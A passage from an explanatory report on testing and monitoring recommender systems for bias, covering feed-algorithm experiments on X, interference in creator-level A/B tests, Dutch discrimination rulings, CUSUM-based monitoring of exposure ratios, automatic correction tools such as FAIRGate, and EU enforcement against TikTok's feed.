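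When the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians, and all four reach the same 100 people on the old timeline and 200 people each on the new one. Every politician's amplification is 100%. But if the first party's politicians both reach the same 200 people, while the second party's reach 400 people between them, the first party's amplification is 100% and the second's is 300%. A team has to decide whether it is asking about individual providers or the group's combined audience.

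This was strong evidence that the personalised timeline gave some parties more reach, but it didn't identify the reason. To look for one, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 American users from February 2023. Right-leaning accounts again gained more from the algorithm, but that gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for agitating posts, attention from Elon Musk, verification and other traits. They conclude that the algorithm probably rewarded how these accounts behaved rather than their politics. However, left-leaning accounts still lost exposure relative to neutral ones after these controls, which therefore didn't explain the whole difference between left and right.

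A newer experiment shows why it matters when a company withholds its system from researchers. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. A browser extension recorded what some of them saw in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. The share of conservative posts was about 20% higher, and that of liberal posts 3% higher.

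People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, because people kept following the accounts they had already found. A company that turns its ranking off for a month may therefore see little change and wrongly conclude that ranking had no effect. Twitter's 1% control group avoided this problem because its users had never had the personalised timeline.

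The result on following is less certain than the result on content. It is based on 556 people who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, and people who choose that feed may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

A chronological feed is also a biased standard, since it rewards people who post often. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that, without algorithmic curation, engagement falls but spreads more evenly. It spreads only among accounts that users already follow, so a new creator without followers gains nothing.

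Researchers can also change part of a feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent experiment that used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in X's algorithmic feed. These changes affected how people felt about the opposing party. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes how outsiders can replace the whole recommendation algorithm on open networks such as Bluesky.

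### When one creator's gain is another's loss

Experiments that assign creators to different versions have a problem called interference, which means that one creator's results depend on the version that others get. Suppose a service divides its creators into two random halves, each with 50 of every 100 impressions. It then raises the scores of one half, which now gets 56 impressions and leaves 44 for the other. Comparing the two halves in the standard way gives a gain of 27%. But if the service raises everyone's score by the same amount, each half goes back to 50 impressions, so neither gains.

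*Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured this on Weixin Channels, a large Chinese short-video platform. The study tested a new algorithm for promoted videos by splitting creators and viewers into three separate groups. The first group used the new algorithm for half of its creators and the old one for the other half. The second used only the new algorithm, and the third used only the old one. Viewers could see only creators from their own group, so the second and third groups could be compared without interference.

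In the mixed world, videos with the new algorithm took 56% of the impressions and reached different kinds of viewers. The standard comparison showed a significant improvement in one measure of engagement, but the separate worlds showed a significant decline. A company relying on the standard comparison would therefore have launched an algorithm that made this measure worse.

Separate worlds have their own drawback, since viewers have fewer videos to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this on a large short-video platform by running the same algorithm everywhere and changing only catalogue size. When the catalogue shrank from 70% of creators to 10%, viewing time for new and unfamiliar content fell by 12.3%. The effect on the whole feed was at most about a tenth as large.

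One might expect a huge platform to escape this cost, because 10% of a vast catalogue is still vast. Shen, Li and their colleagues at Snap show that it depends on how rare excellent matches are. If a few videos suit a viewer far better than all the rest, the loss in match quality is approximately

loss = 1 − p^(1÷α)

Here p is the fraction of the catalogue that remains, and α is lower when the best matches stand out more. With p = 0.1 and α = 10, the loss is about 21%, however large the platform is. The tests are consistent with this model but don't prove that it holds on other services.

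Zhan and colleagues instead use a statistical model of how videos compete for each slot, which takes fewer resources. Its estimates from the mixed world came close to those from the separate worlds. However, the method suits late stages with short candidate lists, so it would be less useful for a bias in retrieval.

For the video service, the simplest test may be to randomly assign viewers instead of creators. The team gives a random half of viewers a ranking model with the suspected fault corrected, then compares the older-phone group's share of impressions in the two halves. Within each half, the same model ranks every creator's videos, so no creator gains merely because a rival is still ranked by the old model. This test can't show how creators would respond to more exposure, for example by uploading more.

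The two halves can still affect each other through shared training data. In an example from *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), one group of users gets more recent content and therefore produces more data about it. If the other group's model learns from the same data, its recommendations change too, and the measured difference is no longer the true effect. The team can avoid this by training each model only on its own group's data, but then each model has less data to learn from.

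### Who answers for users' preferences?

Suppose the tests show that viewers do leave blurry videos sooner. Some people would say the system is only reflecting what viewers want. Others would say the company is responsible for the result, because it chose to show those videos less because of that preference.

Some evidence supports the first view. Efstratiou and colleagues note a common criticism of audits with automated accounts: algorithms learn from users, so an audit that leaves out users' behaviour can't isolate what the algorithm adds. In their own data, users with similar politics overlapped more in the accounts they saw on the chronological feed than on the algorithmic one. Much of the political sorting came from users' own choices of whom to follow.

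But the system partly shapes preferences, as the lasting follows in the X experiment suggest. It can also exaggerate them. In the video service, viewers are only 10% less likely to finish older-phone videos than other videos, yet each eligible older-phone video gets about 23% less exposure. If the system only reflects taste, that difference still needs an explanation.

They might reply that ranking should put the best video first, even if it is only slightly better, and that exposure was never supposed to be proportional to completion rates. That position is coherent, but the company is still choosing how to allocate exposure, and viewers' tastes don't determine that choice.

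The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch anti-discrimination authority, has twice placed responsibility on the company. In 2023 it considered the case of Breeze, a dating app whose operator suspected that its matching algorithm discriminated against dark-skinned users. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) reports that the institute found the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze must prevent the discrimination.

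The second decision, in February 2025, concerned job adverts on Facebook. The television station KVIA reports that the campaign group Global Witness had found that adverts for mechanics went mainly to men and those for preschool teachers mainly to women. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the institute decided Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this. The institute also put the burden of proof on Meta, which had failed to show that the algorithm did not discriminate. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the case concerned indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Under this approach, an advertiser or platform can't defend a skewed result just by saying that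 men click on mechanic jobs more often.

Experiments can settle much of the factual dispute by measuring how strong a preference is when the system shows both kinds of video equally often, how much ranking magnifies it, and whether it changes after months of different recommendations. They can't determine which preferences a company should act on. A taste for sharp pictures seems harmless in an entertainment feed, but some creators may earn a living from that feed, and people with less money are more likely to own old phones.

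Even if the preference is real, the company could sharpen blurry videos automatically, limit how much picture quality affects the ranking, or accept the gap and tell creators the reason. An A/B test can estimate how much viewing time each option would lose and how much exposure the group would regain. Someone at the company then has to decide whether the added exposure justifies the lost viewing time.

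## Monitoring a live system

Suppose the video service limits how much picture quality affects its ranking, and the exposure ratio for creators with older phones rises from 0.80 to an average of 1.00. Later changes to the system could undo this improvement, so the team has to keep measuring the ratio and decide in advance what counts as a problem and who will handle it.

There is no standard procedure for monitoring a live system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops at NIST, the US standards agency. The open questions it lists include who should do the monitoring, what they should monitor, and how often. The report is mainly about generative AI, but recommender teams face the same choices.

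### What to track and how often

Only a few metrics should raise alarms, or people will stop reading the alarms. For the video service, the obvious choice is the exposure ratio based on eligible videos. The team should also track the ratio based on all uploads, which would reveal a new filter that rejects the group's videos.

Other figures help explain an alarm. These include the group's share of videos after each stage, its number of uploads, and the share of uploads with no recorded phone model.

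Daily measurement works well for large groups. Feedback loops can widen a gap within days, so quarterly reviews would be too slow, while hourly measurements mostly add noise. Small groups need longer measurement periods. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that a fixed threshold tends to give false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones.

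Suppose the ratio for creators with older phones varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.04. The ratio for a group with a sixteenth as many creators would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.16. If both groups had an alarm limit of 0.88, the small group would set off a false alarm every four or five days. Averaging its ratio over 16 days would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.04, but the team would learn of a real problem later.

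Ferrara uses the term "no-power zone" for cases where a group's data are too weak to reveal a gap. A dashboard should mark such groups as having too little data, because a green light would suggest that someone had checked and found no gap.

### Which baseline to use

The team can compare today's ratio with a target or with past ratios. Past ratios alone are a poor standard. Before the repair, a monitor that used the previous year as its baseline would never have flagged a ratio of 0.80.

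A baseline that the team keeps updating can also hide a slow decline. Suppose the ratio starts at 1.00 and falls by 0.01 a month, and the team compares each month with the one before. No single fall looks important, but after a year the ratio is 0.88. The video service should therefore keep 1.00 as its baseline and use past data only to learn how much the ratio normally varies. If the team has a good reason to change the baseline, it should record the reason and who approved the change.

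### A fixed limit compared with CUSUM

Suppose some months after the repair the average ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.94, while the daily standard deviation stays at 0.04. The simplest monitor raises an alarm whenever a day's ratio falls below a fixed limit. A common limit is three standard deviations below the baseline, or 0.88 in this case. After the fall, that limit is only 1.5 standard deviations below the new average, so the ratio drops below it on about one day in 15, and the team waits about 15 days on average for an alarm.

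CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small shortfalls over time. Each day the team calculates

score = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's score + 1.00 − today's ratio − 0.02)

and an alarm follows when the score reaches 0.20. The 0.02 is called the slack. It stops the score from growing when the ratio is only slightly below the baseline, and the score can't fall below zero, so a run of good days doesn't build up credit against later bad ones.

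Here is how the score might develop after the slip:

| Day | Exposure ratio | Added to the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

CUSUM raises an alarm on day 5, although no single day comes close to 0.88. On average, the score gains 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 a day, so it reaches 0.20 in about five days. The exact average is slightly longer, at 5.75 days for these settings, according to a table from the statistics software maker JMP.

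The next table compares the two methods for slips of different sizes. It assumes that daily readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, and that the team watches only for falls:

| Average ratio | Days until the fixed limit fires | Days until CUSUM fires |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (false alarm) | 740 | 930 |
| 0.98 | 160 | 38 |
| 0.96 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.94 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.88 | 2 | 3 |

CUSUM detects small and medium drops much sooner than the fixed limit and gives fewer false alarms. The fixed limit is slightly faster only for large drops. A team could raise the fixed limit to 0.90 and detect a drop to 0.94 in about six days, but it would get a false alarm about every 160 days.

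The slack determines what size of fall CUSUM detects fastest. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university slides by Bourazas (2026), recommends setting the slack to half the size of the shift that the team wants to catch. A slack of 0.02 suits a fall of 0.04, and 0.03 would be slightly better for a fall to 0.94. The alarm limit sets the balance between detection speed and false alarms. A team that also worries about the group getting too much exposure can run a second score for rises, but this roughly halves the time between false alarms, to 465 days.

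### Where false alarms come from

#### Many metrics

One false alarm in 930 days is acceptable for a single monitor, but a team running 200 such monitors gets one about every five days. The corrections for testing many groups address the same problem for a single search. For CUSUM, the team can raise the limit from 0.20 to 0.32. All 200 monitors together then give about one false alarm every three months, but the slip to 0.94 takes about nine days to detect instead of six.

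#### Days that resemble each other

The figures above assume that each day's ratio is independent of the previous day's. In practice, a popular video can reduce everyone else's impressions for a week. CUSUM is especially sensitive to this because it adds up runs of low days. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5, the average time between false alarms falls from two and a half years to roughly a month or two.

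The team can find a suitable limit by running the monitor on a long stretch of its own past data with no known fault. It should keep the days in order, since shuffling them would remove the dependence between them. It can then lower the ratio by 0.06 from a chosen date onwards and count how many days the monitor takes to detect the drop.

#### Weekends and holidays

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a weekly pattern. It tracks the share of the Google Play Store's moderation decisions that were made by software in December 2025, for content in different languages. For Italian and English, the share stayed above 90% all month. For German, it often fell below 80% on weekdays but approached 100% at weekends, perhaps because fewer German-speaking moderators worked then.

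Suppose the video service's ratio averages 1.02 on weekdays and 0.95 at weekends, so the weekly average is 1.00. An ordinary weekend adds about 0.06 to the CUSUM score, and the weekdays cancel it. But if every day of a two-week school holiday resembles a weekend day, the score passes 0.20 on the seventh day. Comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays removes the weekly pattern, and comparing holidays with last year's holidays helps with the yearly one.

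Adjusting for regular patterns can hide a real bias. If a group loses exposure every weekend because nobody is there to reverse a filter's mistakes, subtracting the usual weekend drop removes the loss from the chart. The team should find out why a pattern exists before adjusting for it.

#### Looking repeatedly

If a team calculates a new 95% confidence interval from fresh data every day for 30 days, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%. A team that acts on the first significant result will therefore often act on a false one.

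CUSUM avoids this if the team sets its limit by the time between false alarms, because that figure already allows for a look every day. Another solution is an interval that stays valid however often people look. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, distinguish two guarantees that a monitor can offer:

- With a pointwise guarantee, the interval on any one chosen day has a 95% chance of containing the true value.
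- With a uniform guarantee, there is a 95% chance that every interval contains it, on all days including future ones.

The uniform guarantee lets a team stop at any moment and trust the result. But it also makes the intervals wider, so confirming a gap takes more data.

Both guarantees assume that the system's behaviour doesn't change, but engineers may retrain a recommender every day. Averaging over a system's whole life also hides recent problems. After 300 days at 1.00 and 30 days at 0.94, the overall average is still 0.995. These monitors therefore suit questions about one fixed version, such as whether a new model treats two groups equally during a trial. CUSUM is better for detecting changes.

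### Current tools and the evidence for them

Amazon SageMaker Clarify is the best-known commercial product for this purpose. Amazon's guide *Bias drift for models in production* explains how Clarify's scheduled checks work. The customer chooses a bias metric and an allowed range, such as −0.1 to 0.1. On a schedule, such as every two days, Clarify calculates the metric on the latest data and uses resampling to put a confidence interval around it. It raises an alert only if the confidence interval lies entirely outside the allowed range.

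This prevents many false alarms, but each check does not use the earlier results. Suppose four checks in a row find gaps of 0.12, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.13, each with a margin of 0.04. All four intervals overlap the allowed range, so Clarify raises no alert. But if the checks are independent, the four results combined put the gap significantly above 0.1.

AWS closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026, and plans no new features, though existing customers can continue to use it, according to its *Clarify availability change*. AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis* says that Model Monitor, the service that runs the scheduled checks, closed to new customers on the same date. AWS now advises teams to calculate the metrics with their own code and run it on a schedule. This is reasonable for a recommender team, which would have needed its own code for an exposure ratio anyway. Clarify's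 standard metrics compare groups by their predicted and actual outcomes, which suits a loan model better than a ranked list.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) tested CUSUM on the fairness of classifiers, which sort people into categories such as likely or unlikely to repay a loan. The study applied a standard correction to each model to reduce the gap between groups, then simulated the gap gradually returning 60% of the way to its original size. The monitor added up any excess in the gap over 0.11 (an accepted gap of 0.1 plus a slack of 0.01) and raised an alert when the total passed 0.1.

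The 21 models fell into three groups:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Alert within two steps, because the correction had never brought the gap below 0.1 | 9 |
| Alert seven or eight steps into the simulated drift | 5 |
| No alert | 7 |

The gap for one model in the last row drifted from 0.01 to about 0.13, which is above the accepted level, but the simulation ended before the excess had added up to 0.1. A slow monitor can miss gradual drift if it does not run for long enough.

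Some of the early alerts came from poor measurement. The metric compared the best-off and worst-off groups, however small, and one test set contained a single Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, one of the nine models had a gap of only 0.08. The other models included in this check still had gaps above 0.1.

FairMon, the tool that Baumeister and colleagues used on the Google Play data, makes it easier to run a fairness metric. A team writes a fairness rule as a short formula, and the tool checks it as decisions arrive, plots the values and marks every violation in red. A setting steadies the estimates when there are few decisions. The tool doesn't help a team choose the right metric.

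None of these sources reports a test on a recommender system whose treatment of groups had really drifted:

| Tool or study | What it monitored | Recommender? | Real drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify, as AWS describes it | Customers' live predictions | No results given | No results given |
| Narla | Classifiers on public datasets | No | No, simulated |
| Baumeister and colleagues | Court risk scores and Google Play moderation | No | Real changes over a month, with no known fault to find |
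| Henzinger and colleagues | Examples of bank lending and college admissions | No | No, they assume a fixed system |

LinkedIn's alerts for unusual effects in A/B tests are a partial precedent for using CUSUM to monitor a recommender. They ran on a live site, but they compared two versions of a product at the same time and did not follow one system over months. The case for CUSUM on a recommender therefore rests mostly on its mathematics and its long use in factories. The mathematics is sound, but a team still has to check that its data roughly meet the method's assumptions.

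### What a dashboard still misses

Like a pre-launch audit, a dashboard covers only the groups and harms that somebody listed. An average can also hide differences within a listed group. If creators with older phones have a ratio of 1.15 in cities and 0.85 in the countryside, and both areas have the same number of eligible videos, the group's ratio is 1.00. Equal exposure may also benefit one group less. The ranking model could show videos from older phones to people who don't speak the creators' language, and those impressions would still count as exposure.

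The team has to keep collecting evidence that doesn't depend on its existing metrics. It should continue to read complaints, talk to creators who have not complained and, every few months, search for affected groups. Someone should also look at a random sample of real feeds, since an odd result that is obvious on the screen may not show up in an average.

### Adding, revising and retiring metrics

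A confirmed complaint or a search result that holds up on fresh data is a good reason to add a metric. The team should write down why the metric was added, exactly how to calculate it, who responds to an alarm and when the team will next review it. Each new metric adds false alarms, so the team may need to raise the limits that trigger an alarm.

The members of a group can change even if nobody edits its definition. If an older phone is defined as one released more than four years ago, newer models join the group every month. Their cameras are better than those of the phones already in it, so the ratio may rise even though the system still treats blurry videos as badly as before. The team can check for this by also calculating the ratio for a fixed list of phones.

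When the team revises a metric, it should calculate the old and new versions side by side for a couple of months. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a jump on the day of the switch came from the system or from the new formula.

A team can reasonably retire a metric when the product no longer has the feature it measures, or when another metric always gives the same warning sooner. A long period without alerts is a poor reason, because a successful repair also stops the alerts. If the metric is too expensive to calculate daily, the team can calculate it monthly instead. The team should keep a retired metric's code and results in case the problem returns.

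### Who must act

An alarm without an owner is easy to ignore, particularly as engineers don't usually treat bias as an emergency. The video service could agree on rules like these before it turns the monitor on:

| Finding | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM alarm, and the weekly average is still above 0.90 | Ranking team | Two weeks |
| Weekly average below 0.90, or a gap that grows every day | Head of ranking | Two days |
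| Weekly average below 0.80, or likely harm to people's access to work or housing | Head of product, with legal advice | Same day |

The exact figures are a matter of judgement. They matter less than whether the person named can order a rollback (a return to an earlier version) and whether someone else can do so during holidays.

### Responding to an alarm

The team first confirms that the change is real by checking the logs and recalculating the ratio with a different reasonable definition. It also checks whether one creator explains the drop. If the popular creator who gets 30,000 of the group's daily impressions stops uploading, the group's ratio falls from 1.00 to about 0.82, and CUSUM raises an alarm within about two days. With that creator left out of both periods, the ratio is about 0.82 before and after, so the system has not changed how it treats the group's other creators.

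The team can also use CUSUM to estimate when the slip began. It probably started soon after the last day the score was zero, so the team can look up which models, filters and app versions changed around that date. The estimate may be wrong by several days, and a change made around that date may not be the cause. The causal tests used for the original gap apply here too.

Severity depends on how much people lose, how many people are affected, and whether the loss is reversible. The group gets 150,000 impressions a day at a ratio of 1.00 and 141,000 at 0.94, a loss of 9,000 a day, or between four and five per creator. It typically loses about 135,000 impressions before the fixed limit triggers an alert, compared with 54,000 under CUSUM. This hardly matters to a hobbyist, but on a job site the same percentage loss could mean that someone never hears about a vacancy.

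If the bias began with a recent release and the harm is serious, a rollback is usually the quickest response, and the team can do it before fully understanding the fault. But a rollback doesn't remove the data that the faulty version produced. The next model may learn the same bias if it trains on that data, so the team should mark the affected dates and consider excluding their data from training or giving it less weight.

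A rollback may be impossible if the old version has a security flaw, or pointless if the cause is a change in what people upload. The team then needs a repair, and should check who loses from the repair. The 9,000 impressions that go back to creators with older phones each day come from other creators. Each loses about one impression per day if the loss is spread over all 8,000 of them, but 30 if it falls entirely on 300 new creators.

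A correction can also improve a ratio by treating everyone worse. In Narla's data from the loan company Lending Club, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction, the ratio was 0.97, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in each of the four groups, up from under 4%. Only 20% actually defaulted. Part of the increase came from a change in how the method chose its cut-off, but none of the increase would have been visible from the ratio alone.

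Narla's correction widened the gap in three of the four cases where it was originally below 0.05. A team alerted to a small gap should therefore test any repair on a small share of viewers first, but could also reasonably leave the system alone.

After the repair, the team resets the score to zero and continues to monitor the ratio, as well as figures for anyone the repair may have disadvantaged. If the harm is mild, the team can keep a small random share of viewers on the unrepaired version for a few weeks. Comparing the two groups shows whether the repair caused the improvement or the ratio would have recovered anyway.

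### Automatic correction

All this takes days or weeks, so it is tempting to let software correct each list before a user sees it. Jain, Ayiku and Fletcher (2026), in *FAIRGate*, describe a system of this kind, published in October. A conventional recommender first produces 100 candidates and a list of ten. A language model then receives figures about the list, such as how much space each genre takes up, and chooses from five policies:

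- add less popular items
- give more exposure to groups that have had too little
- limit how much one group dominates
- keep the list close to the user's past tastes
- make no change

The language model proposes swaps but can't create its own policy. Ordinary code carries out the swaps, and a separate check rejects the result if the list loses too much relevance or breaks another rule. The system records every step.

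Jain and colleagues tested FAIRGate on stored ratings from 1,000 MovieLens users. The share of less popular films in the lists rose from 10.6% to 12.8%, and accuracy was no lower than the original recommender's. In 61% of cases, the final list satisfied the policy the system had chosen, compared with 9% when the system applied the policies in a fixed order.

The 61% is less impressive because the language model helped set the test that it then passed. The researchers also calculated which policy would have produced the largest gain for each user. FAIRGate's choice matched that policy 29% of the time, compared with 45% for the fixed order. The final check rejected only 1.7% of the repairs, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the check would stop bad ones. The groups were film genres, and no real creators were affected. The researchers did not test the system on live users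 or on data that changed over time, which they name as a subject for later work.

An automatic corrector can also hide the fault it corrects. Suppose it raises the scores of videos from older phones by whatever amount keeps their exposure ratio at 1.00. In March this takes a boost of 5%, and by June it takes 20%. The ratio stays flat even though the ranking model is getting worse. The team should monitor the size of the correction as well as the ratio.

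Software that reacts immediately to every low reading will also respond to chance variation, and it may take exposure from a group that no metric covers. It works only on harms that somebody has already described. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to add any missing policy before the system is in use, so FAIRGate could not have discovered the problem with older phones. A sensible design would cap the size of automatic corrections, log them, and call in a person when they reach the cap.

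### What EU law requires

In the European Union, Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to carry out a risk assessment at least once a year. Under Article 35, their measures against those risks must be reasonable, proportionate and effective. The risks can include discrimination, but the Act doesn't prescribe a bias metric or an alarm limit.

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken these rules. The finding concerns harmful repetition, not bias between groups. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more users interact with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, and this can harm them when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. A separate finding from February 2026, described in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design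 in breach*, concerns features such as infinite scroll.

TikTok can still examine the evidence and respond, but it faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue if the Commission confirms the breach (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The company has called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

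The dispute is still useful to anyone who monitors bias, because it partly concerns a metric that didn't measure what it was meant to. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report. TikTok uses models that break up runs of similar videos when each video is allowed but many in a row could be harmful. The report rated the remaining risk as only medium and cited as evidence the number of rule-breaking videos TikTok had removed. That number can't show whether the models work, because they are meant for videos that break no rules. TikTok also counted how many people used its tools for controlling the feed, which doesn't show whether their feeds changed.

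Isola argues that the right test is how often and for how long users still get harmful runs of similar videos. TikTok could track both daily with the methods above. Comparing the results between age groups or between men and women would show whether these runs affect some groups more than others.
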